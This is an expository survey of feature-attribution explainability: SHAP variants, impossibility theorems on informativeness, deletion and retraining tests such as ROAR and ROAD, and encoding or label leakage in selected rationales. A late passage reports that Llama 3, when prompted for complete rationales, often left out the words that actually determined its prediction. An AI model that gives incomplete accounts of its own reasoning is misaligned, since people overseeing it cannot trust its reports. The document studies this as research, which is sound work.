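SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, so if the baseline is far from the input, the attributions also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two models can behave identically near an input and still get different attributions from these methods. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) instead makes small random changes of adjustable size to the input, and credits a feature for how much fixing its value reduces the variation in the output. This keeps the explanation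 local but can hide the direction of a feature's effect. In a linear model, the attribution depends on the square of a feature's weight, so a feature that raises the score looks the same as one that lowers it equally steeply.

### Two meanings of an absent feature

SHAP often replaces an absent feature with values drawn from a dataset rather than a single baseline. Interventional SHAP draws these values without regard to the features that are still present, while conditional SHAP draws only values that tend to occur alongside those features. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

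Suppose a model approves anyone with a steady job and ignores repayment records. Half of all applicants have both a job and a clean record, and the other half have neither. The average score is 0.5 and an approved applicant scores 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features. Interventional SHAP assigns all of it to the job. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.25 to each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other. A model that used only the repayment record would get the same conditional attributions, so they can't show which feature the model uses.

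Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used.

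*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an "indirect influence" debate over whether a feature should count if it has no effect on the output but helps to predict features that do. Chen and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a bank's model to a rejected applicant, and the conditional version for using a model to learn about the world.

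Their evidence for the first recommendation is weaker than it looks. They ranked each loan applicant's features by both versions and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, so this ranking was almost certain to do better.

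In the second experiment, which is a fairer test, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 because it gives some credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped, so it describes the biology better but the model less accurately.

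Interventional SHAP therefore seems the better choice for faithfulness to the model, but it can miss indirect dependence on a characteristic. A lender's model may exclude a protected characteristic and still depend on it through correlated features. Interventional SHAP assigns that characteristic zero attribution, whereas conditional SHAP can expose the link. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

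*FADO* (2026) points out that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP measures what would happen if a feature changed in the real world. If the applicant lost her job, she might also start missing repayments. Interventional SHAP ignores that effect, and conditional SHAP includes any correlation between job loss and missed repayments, whether or not one causes the other.

The name "SHAP" doesn't tell a reader which version produced the numbers. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used form of SHAP for models made of decision trees, use the interventional version by default. The conditional version is harder to compute because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another for every subset that might be present. Ease of reading is a poor basis for choosing between versions. In *Rethinking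 XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every absent feature independently of all the others, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

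## Can a faithful explanation tell the reader nothing new about the model?

Suppose the lender explains an approved loan by saying "The model gave you a score of 1." This is completely faithful but useless, because the applicant already knew her score. It still gets the maximum of 1 on both of Dasgupta and colleagues' measures, consistency and scope sufficiency, because everyone who receives this explanation has the same score.

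Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* to argue that faithfulness is not enough and that an explanation should also narrow down what the model could be. They have since revised the paper's main definition.

### What an explanation rules out

Their framework begins with what the reader already knows. Let ℱ be the class of models that the reader thinks possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The actual model is f, and x₀ is the input to explain. The prediction and the explanation each narrow the class:

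ℱ_predict = all models g in ℱ with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

ℱ_explain = all models g in ℱ_predict that have the same explanation at x₀ as f

An explanation is trivial if the two sets are equal and non-trivial if ℱ_explain is smaller. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses AND, OR or the average. All three models give her a score of 1 and SHAP values of (0.5, 0.5), so the SHAP explanation rules out none of them and is trivial. If she instead learns how far the score would drop if each feature were removed on its own, she can identify the model, because the drops are (1, 1) for AND, (0, 0) for OR and (0.5, 0.5) for the average.

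However, an explanation that rules out only a few models may be of little use. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps at a threshold. If a tree approves everyone above a certain income and the applicant earns £50,000, a gradient of 0 shows only that the threshold isn't exactly £50,000. The explanation is non-trivial, but the threshold could still be a fraction of a penny lower.

Günther and colleagues therefore compare ℱ_predict and ℱ_explain by their predictions on a random sample of inputs. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is a positive probability that some model in ℱ_predict makes predictions on the sample that no model in ℱ_explain can match. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every set of predictions possible before the explanation is still possible after it. The 2025 version instead compared how well the two sets could fit random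 labels. Every explanation informative under the old definition is informative under the new one, but not vice versa, so the negative results are now stronger.

The answer depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose the applicant doesn't know that there are only three candidates, but knows that the score is 0 at (0, 0) and always stays between 0 and 1. The difference between the two SHAP values is f(1, 0) − f(0, 1), so she learns from equal values that a job alone and a clean record alone get the same score. The SHAP explanation is informative here, although it was trivial for three candidates. But she doesn't know what that score is, so she can't tell whether she would still get the loan if she lost her job. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

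### When explanations become informative

Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation, assuming that the features are continuous. The SHAP results are for the interventional version.

| Explanation | If the model can be arbitrarily complex | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uninformative | Limits on the model's slope and on how fast the slope changes |
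| SHAP | Uninformative | A limit on tree depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Uninformative | A limit on tree depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | Informative | No limit needed |
| Weak counterfactual | Uninformative | A limit on tree depth, or a limit on slope plus the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | Informative | No limit needed |

If the reader knows that the model is linear, its score and gradient at a single point determine it. With one feature, a score of 5 and a slope of 2 at x = 2 can only come from 2x + 1. But if the model may deviate from a straight line by even a tiny amount, the gradient becomes uninformative.

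Suppose g is any model that agrees with f at x₀ but has a different slope there. We can draw a ball around x₀ small enough to contain none of the sample points, replace g with f near the centre, and join the two smoothly before the edge. The new model has f's gradient at x₀ and g's predictions on the whole sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out those predictions. The change in output can be very small. Adding (1/k) sin(kc(x − x₀)) to a model changes its slope at x₀ by c but never moves its output by more than 1/k. With k = 1,000 and c = −4, a slope of 2 becomes −2 while the output moves by at most 0.001.

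Limiting the slope doesn't solve this, because the slope can still turn sharply within a tiny region. The reader also needs a limit β on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. It then follows that

|f(x) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)| ≤ (β/2) ‖x − x₀‖²

Suppose a model with one feature has a score of 0.6, a slope of 0.5 and β = 2. If the feature rises by 0.1, the new score must be between 0.64 and 0.66. If it rises by 0.5, the range is 0.60 to 1.10, which is too wide to be much help.

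SHAP is also vulnerable, even though it runs the model on inputs far from x₀. Its values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on how the model scores inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When the features are continuous, a random sample has no chance of containing such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore match f at all of those inputs, give any score we like in a tiny box around each sample point, and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the average. Its SHAP values at x₀ are then the same as f's.

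Even when a model is a sum of trees that each use one feature, which SHAP describes exactly, the SHAP values for one input tell the reader little about how the model treats other inputs. Each feature's SHAP value is its tree's output minus that tree's average output, so it gives only one point on the tree's curve. If an income of £50,000 gets +0.2, an income of £50,100 could still get almost any value.

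A known limit on depth helps because a tree with K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves, each with a single score. Fitting a large enough sample can use up every leaf, leaving the tree no freedom to adjust its average. The SHAP values give the true average, since they sum to f(x₀) minus it, so predictions that would force a different average are impossible. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, but one with 20 can have over a million, and the proof requires roughly that many sample points before the explanation rules anything out.

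Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Suppose two features always have equal values, so all real inputs lie on the diagonal of a square. The model divides the square into a grid and gives each cell a constant score, and the reader already knows the average score over real inputs. To explain an input x₀, interventional SHAP combines this average with the score of x₀'s own cell and the scores of cells off the diagonal, where there are no real inputs. We can therefore change the scores of all the other diagonal cells without affecting the SHAP values, as long as the average stays the same.

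An anchor is a rule with a stated precision, such as "95% of applicants with a steady job and an income above £40,000 get the same decision as you." The exceptions could be anywhere, including at every sample point the rule covers, because tiny boxes around those points use up almost none of the 5%. At 100% precision there are no exceptions, so the reader knows the decision for everyone the rule covers.

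A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision. A strong counterfactual is the closest such input, so everything closer to x₀ gets the original decision. Günther and colleagues observe that practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so users normally receive weak ones. A weak counterfactual becomes informative if the lender also reports its score and a limit L on how much the score can change per unit of distance. If the score is s above the approval threshold, every input within a distance of s/L of the counterfactual must also get approval.

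Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same complex classes, because a flexible model can satisfy each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny region. Overlapping anchors are an exception, since two imperfect rules can combine into a perfect one.

### Guessing from an attribution

People usually consult an attribution to answer a specific question. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score or lower it, and she chooses an answer after seeing the attribution. Specificity is her probability of correctly answering "raise" and sensitivity is her probability of correctly answering "lower", each calculated for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin would give 0.5 for both. For any attribution method that has additive completeness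 and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, they prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat the coin. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The problem arises under additive completeness even with a single feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with f(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness requires attributions to sum to this change, so x gets an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1. A reader who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart. If she is asked whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output, and she answers "raise" with probability p, she is right about the first function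 with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p.

Linearity helps extend the argument to many features. In a model that adds up one-feature terms, each feature's attribution depends only on its term's value at the input and its value, or average value, at the baseline. The term can have any shape elsewhere, provided the model class is rich enough to include that shape, as neural networks easily are.

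The gradient, which lacks additive completeness, does distinguish the two functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer questions about very small changes for which SHAP and integrated gradients fail. This is compatible with the result that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions. Every differentiable function has some neighbourhood in which its slope at x₀ is a good guide, but the gradient alone doesn't show how small that neighbourhood is.

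A worst-case inequality doesn't show whether attributions work for typical models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for some simple polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. To see how this happens, suppose f(x) = x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the SHAP value is x² − 1/3. At x = 0.5 it is about −0.08, even though increasing x would raise the output. The sign of the SHAP value matches the sign of the slope for exactly half of all inputs.

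They also tested trained models, with ten neural networks for each of eight datasets and 20 examples. For every possible cut-off, they plotted how often an attribution-based test made a correct detection against how often it gave a false alarm. Guessing produces a diagonal line on such a plot, and the attribution methods' curves were close to it.

Attributions can still answer questions that resemble the comparisons used to compute them, as in Han and colleagues' experiment on life expectancy. Bilodeau and colleagues study questions about other changes to the input.

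### Certainty and likelihood

"Informative" has a narrower meaning in these theorems than in ordinary speech. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it makes some predictions impossible, not just extremely unlikely. Suppose we draw 100 applicants at random from those covered by the anchor with 95% precision. The probability that all 100 get the opposite decision is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. The anchor is still uninformative by this definition because it doesn't rule that out, even though someone who used it to guess decisions would be right 95% of the time.

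SHAP also reveals something about the model as a whole. If an applicant scores 0.9 and her SHAP values sum to 0.6, the average score must be 0.3. If no score is negative, at most a third of applicants can score 0.9 or more. She learns this even though it doesn't restrict the model's scores on any finite sample. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of their framework for future work. Until someone develops one, their results show only that explanations of complex models guarantee very little, not that these explanations contain no evidence.

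The definition also gives no weight to inputs that have no chance of appearing in a random sample. Suppose a refused applicant learns the smallest rise in income that would get her the loan if everything else stayed the same. That may be what she wanted to know, but under this definition the explanation is uninformative for complex models, because a random applicant will almost never match her exactly on every other continuous feature.

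The assumption of continuous features also matters, because loan records contain many yes-or-no entries and whole numbers. If there are finitely many possible inputs and each has a positive probability, a large enough sample can include all of them, so every non-trivial explanation is informative. This is why the SHAP values (0.5, 0.5) were informative about a model with only four possible inputs. But the definition accepts any positive probability, however small, so an explanation can be informative and still be useless in practice.

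If training reliably favours smooth functions, the class of plausible models is smaller than the theorems assume. Günther and colleagues don't measure how constrained trained models are, but they point out that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances often make sense to people. That fits their theorem, but it is evidence of how plausible the gradients seem to people. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are more relevant, and they suggest that for some questions the problem extends to ordinary networks. A reader who believes that networks are generally smooth would still need to know the number β.

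Even a simple model can get a bad explanation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives small worked examples in which SHAP scores are misleading, including a model with real-valued outputs. SHAP depends only on the model's average output for each set of fixed features, so any two models with the same averages get the same scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and free of ties. Rankings based on a single model can reverse up to half the time after retraining. Combining many models gives a stable ranking but leaves the correlated features tied. An applicant who plans to reapply next year may therefore learn little from a ranking that is accurate for this year's model.

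### Bounds and queries

A developer can make a gradient informative by stating how far from x₀ it is reliable. Günther and colleagues propose reporting two numbers with the gradient, a radius r and a rate δ. Within distance r of x₀, the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance, so the earlier inequality holds there with δ in place of β. They prove that adding these numbers makes gradients informative even for the class of models with limited slopes, where the gradient alone was not.

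The model has to be smooth, and the reader has to know that it is. The stated numbers must also be correct, and testing a few nearby points can't establish that they hold everywhere within the radius.

In 2025, Günther and colleagues wrote that without such assurances current explanations are "meaningless" for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses, and doubted that they could satisfy the European Union AI Act's right to an explanation. In their revised discussion, they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. This seems right, because a developer can check a suggestion before acting on it. For example, when LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a developer could delete the word and run the classifier again.

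Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach more generally: deciding what the question is, then running the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that direct queries, about 20,000 for a model with ten features, can succeed where SHAP and integrated gradients do no better than guessing. Calculating SHAP exactly for ten features takes about as many runs, even if each of the 1,024 subsets is averaged over only 20 people from the dataset. For the lending models, running (1, 0) and (0, 1) is enough to reveal everything.

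Queries don't provide certainty about an arbitrarily complex model either, since it could behave differently on the next input. But a random sample can be used to estimate how often a behavior occurs, and the accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on the model's complexity. If the model approves 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants similar to the one in question, its approval rate for such applicants is very probably between 93% and 97%. An applicant usually can't run the lender's model, though, so she has to rely on the lender or an auditor to run the queries that matter to her.

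## What goes wrong when an explanation is tested by deleting features?

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, and the deletion and insertion curves all require running a model on inputs with parts missing. This is harmless in the lending models, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinary applicants. But a film review with half its words deleted is off-distribution, or unlike anything in a sentiment classifier's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

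### Lost information or a strange input?

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage got 63.53% right, so most of the useful information was still there and the first network couldn't use it.

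Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that off-distribution inputs are a problem but give a different reason. They object that the size of the drop in score can depend on chance factors in training. They argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some features and the score fell.

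Suppose a language model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester deletes a word by replacing it with a special mask token. The mask token never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine the model's score for it. Two training runs with different random starting weights might give the mask positive scores of 0.9 and 0.2. If both models give "superb" a score of 0.95, its comprehensiveness (the drop in score when it is deleted) is 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

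Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. This seems the better objection for anyone explaining one particular model. The drop of 0.75 is real, but it mostly measures how the second model reacts to a token that no user will ever type. Ablation inside a network can cause the same problem.

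### Retraining without the important features

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels (the top 30%, say) with an average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should mean that information was lost. ROAR rates an attribution as better when the drop is larger.

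Gradients and integrated gradients did no better on this test than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better.

However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained one. This matters most when features are redundant. For the model that approves anyone with a steady job, suppose again that every applicant has both a job and a clean repayment record or neither. The faithful rationale names only the job. If we delete the job from every application and retrain, the new model will use repayment records and be just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues delete features at several levels to detect when the last redundant feature disappears, but this doesn't improve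 the score of a rationale that correctly names only the job.

Hooker et al. (2019) fitted a linear model to an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They then deleted features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy held steady until they began deleting the informative features.

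But all 16 features share a source of random noise, and the best linear fit uses the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four, so the fitted model depends on all 16. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information in the data, but the cruder test came closer to showing which features the model depends on.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues test the same model they explain, but change how it is trained. For every input in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The model therefore learns from data what to predict when words are missing. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Unlike ROAR, the method can test a single explanation of a single prediction.

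Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to any amount of masking, from no words to all of them. To check that it worked, they use a statistical test to compare the model's internal values for inputs masked according to an explanation with its values for randomly masked inputs. A low p-value indicates that an input is off-distribution, but a high one doesn't prove that it is in-distribution. In experiments on 16 datasets, explanation methods that mask words were generally more faithful than those that use gradients. Han and colleagues' results on life expectancy suggest some caution about this comparison, because the methods that did best again change the input in the same way as the test.

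Redundant features remain a problem. If the lender's model trains on incomplete applications, it will learn to rely on the repayment record when the job is hidden, because job and repayment record always go together. Deleting the job then doesn't change the score, even if the model uses only the job when it has both. Madsen and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the attribution after each round of masking. Once the job is hidden, the repayment record becomes the top feature, and hiding that too lowers the score.

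Both methods require control over training, so a developer can use them when building a model, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't. Retraining it would produce a different model from the one being audited.

### When the selection gives away the answer

Retraining an evaluator on the explanations creates another problem. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, and every review contains at least one full stop and one comma. An explanation method classifies each review as positive or negative, then selects a full stop as the rationale if it is positive and a comma if it is negative. An evaluator trained to predict the sentiment from the rationale alone soon learns that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and it gets every review right.

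The rationales are perfect by that measure, yet neither punctuation mark carries any sentiment. The method classifies the review itself and encodes the answer in its choice of mark. An encoding explanation like this one reveals the answer through which features were selected, beyond the information in their values. A classifier trained only on whole reviews would not have learned the code and could probably infer little from a lone comma. The evaluator learned it because it was retrained on such inputs.

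In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found real methods doing this. L2X and INVASE each train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. On pictures of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one selected pixel per picture, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels.

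One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but the selector can reserve a different pixel for each of the ten digits, and the predictor can learn which pixel stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective itself can lead to this behaviour. Its best solution selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises larger selections.

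Jethani and colleagues also point out that an explanation can omit a control-flow feature, meaning one that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may be such a feature. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to pass on, and the predictor can infer the result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits the troponin result, even though the prediction depends on it.

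Image attributions can leak in the same way without any joint training. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR deletes it, and the retrained network can classify the picture from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the attribution a bad score.

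To see how much the holes reveal in practice, they trained a network on the deletion masks alone, with no pixel values, for a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full photographs. They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

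Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the altered image, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side largely determines the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is what the tester wants to measure, which is how much the remaining pixel values reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second is how much the mask itself reveals about the class. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the holes are plainly visible, and then everything the mask reveals counts toward the score.

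### Scoring with random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to catch such codes. The tester trains one evaluator on inputs from which features have been dropped at random, with a coin flip for each feature. The training maximises

E[log q(y | x with only r kept)], with r drawn independently of x

where q is the probability the evaluator gives to the label y. Because the coin flips have nothing to do with the input, the evaluator can't learn any link between the choice of features and the label. At its best, it gives the true probability of each label given the values of the kept features. A lone full stop would get a probability of 0.5, since every review has one.

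When EVAL-X scored L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, slightly better than guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, it fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector called REAL-X, which is trained with a predictor that learns from randomly masked inputs, so that the two can't develop a shared code. REAL-X selected more pixels, and its accuracy under EVAL-X was 86.7%. On chest X-rays, where the task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate with the same selections.

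EVAL-X has its own off-distribution problem. Flipping a coin to keep or remove each of 784 pixels almost always leaves around 392, so the evaluator is trained on almost no images with only one pixel left. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but that comparison is only feasible when there are few subsets. Hase and colleagues repeat an objection made to ROAR, that the evaluator is a different model from the one being explained. Training the evaluator on that model's predictions instead of the true labels can reduce the difference. Even then, EVAL-X, like conditional SHAP, gives a feature credit for what it reveals about other features.

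### Explanations of a chosen class

Many attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, explain the score of one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that the explanation can reveal which class was chosen.

Suppose a patient's record contains one feature suggesting that she will return to hospital and one suggesting that she won't. Together they give a 50% probability that she will return, while the first alone would give 80% and the second alone 20%. If an explanation method is given the true outcome, it ranks the feature that supports that outcome highest. Someone who sees only the top feature then gives the true outcome a probability of 80%, although the whole record supports only 50%. The explanation appears to predict better than the full record because the method used the true outcome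 to choose the top feature.

This is label leakage, and random masking during the evaluator's training doesn't prevent it. The usual solution is to explain the model's predicted class instead of the true one. Jethani and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind can't predict the true label better, on average, than all the features can. But for an individual input, it can still make the predicted class seem more likely than it is. In their example, a patient's discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission is 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

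Their alternative is to choose the subset of features S for which the probabilities of all the classes given only S are as close as possible to those given the whole input. For the discharge summary, this would favour including "denies", because leaving it out moves the probability from 55% to 80%.

### When does a selection leak?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turn these examples into two definitions. Let x_S be the values of the selected features and x_R the values of the rest. A selection method has no label leakage if

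p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, and the method selected S)

and no feature leakage if

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, and the method selected S)

So once we know the values of the chosen features, knowing that the method chose them should give us no further information about the label or the features left out.

They illustrate both kinds of leakage with a label that is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1. Predicting the sum with certainty should take both features, but a method can do it by showing at most one:

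| Input | Sum | What the reader is shown |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | First feature is 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Second feature is 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Second feature is 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | Nothing |

Each row shows something different, so anyone who knows the method can recover both features and the sum.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of selecting a subset of features depends only on the values in that subset. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing features in stages. It starts with none, uses only the values revealed so far to decide what to reveal next or whether to stop, and never hides a feature again.

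The ban on feature leakage is so strict that it rules out some explanations that don't seem misleading. Suppose the lender uses AND and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. If a refused applicant has no job, the method gives that as the reason, and otherwise it gives her poor repayment record. An applicant who is told only about her record can infer that she passed on the job criterion, so the explanation has feature leakage. But under AND a poor record is enough for refusal, with or without a job, so there is no label leakage.

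Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that amounts to label leakage. Let E_S be 1 if the method selects S and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, with positive probability, it shows selected values x_S for which

y and E_S are dependent, given x_S

In the punctuation example, the probability of a positive label is 0.5 given that a review contains a full stop, but 1 given that the method selected the full stop, so the explanation encodes the label in its choice of feature.

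Less absurd rationales can also encode. For example, when a review contains both "great" and "dull", a method might highlight whichever word agrees with the classifier's prediction. The highlighted word is relevant, but a reader who already knows that the review contains "great" learns more about the label from seeing that the method chose it over "dull". The explanation leaves out whatever determined that choice. Puli and colleagues say that "what you see is what you get" when an explanation doesn't encode, meaning that the selected values contain all the information it gives about the label.

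### A penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues then ask whether existing tests detect encoding. They distinguish weak detection, where only non-encoding explanations can get the best possible score, from strong detection, where every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one.

Their main example has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, each decided by a fair coin. The label has a 0.9 probability of matching a when c is 1, and the same probability of matching b when c is 0. We can think of c as the troponin result, a as the heart scan and b as the chest X-ray. An encoding explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

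ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score because, once the relevant scan is gone, the remaining features carry no information about the label and a retrained model can only guess. Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as also scoring the unselected features, but removing the rationale completely instead of masking it. They prove that the same result holds for FRESH, so neither test is even a weak detector.

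EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the label, so higher (closer to 0) is better. Working through the example gives these scores:

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a if c is 1 or b if c is 0 | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
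| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The explanation that includes c gets the best EVAL-X score. But if a rationale may contain only one feature, perhaps to keep it readable, the encoding explanation scores highest. Such limits are common, and deliberately optimising an explanation for EVAL-X can inflate its score further.

STRIPE-X, their replacement, subtracts a penalty:

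STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(E_S; y | x_S)]

The penalty measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond their values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the example it is about 0.10. With α set to 20, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments, the encoding explanation's score falls to −2.48. Non-encoding explanations always score at least −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features. For two equally likely labels this threshold is −0.69, so any lower score is a sign of encoding.

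The tester has to estimate the penalty with a classifier that predicts whether the method would have chosen the features it did, both from their values alone and from their values plus the label. Multiplying the penalty by 20 also multiplies any error in that estimate. A smaller α magnifies the error less but lets more encoding through. The proof shows that for any given pair of one encoding and one non-encoding explanation, some α is large enough. It doesn't give a single value that works for every pair, since an explanation that encodes only slightly needs a larger α.

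Puli and colleagues tried the tests on pictures made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label. ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one, while STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below the threshold. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to avoid it. When allowed only one patch, REAL-X selected the photograph that supplied the label and left out the coloured patch on every picture in the dataset.

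They also tested rationales written by a language model, Llama 3. Each review read "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [another adjective]", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They prompted Llama 3 to predict the sentiment about the film and select all the words its prediction was based on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. Its rationales scored −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

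A reader given only the word "hollow" would conclude that it alone decided the prediction. The prompt had asked for the missing words, so the result shows that asking for a complete rationale may not produce one. The evidence comes from one 2024 model on reviews built from a template, so it doesn't show how often newer models give incomplete rationales for ordinary text.

### Filling in the holes

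STRIPE-X doesn't seem to have become a standard test. For images, researchers more often use ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues designed to make it harder to tell which pixels were deleted. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The altered pictures are also less strange, so Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. When they ranked eight attribution methods using ROAD's replacement pixels, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were deleted first and 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

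ROAD also made the two deletion orders agree more. With a constant filling colour, the rankings of attributions from deleting the most important pixels first and the least important first had a correlation of about zero. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was about 0.6. Leakage helps to explain the disagreement, because a mask that leaks information keeps accuracy high. High accuracy counts against an attribution when the most important pixels are deleted first, but in its favour when the least important are deleted first.

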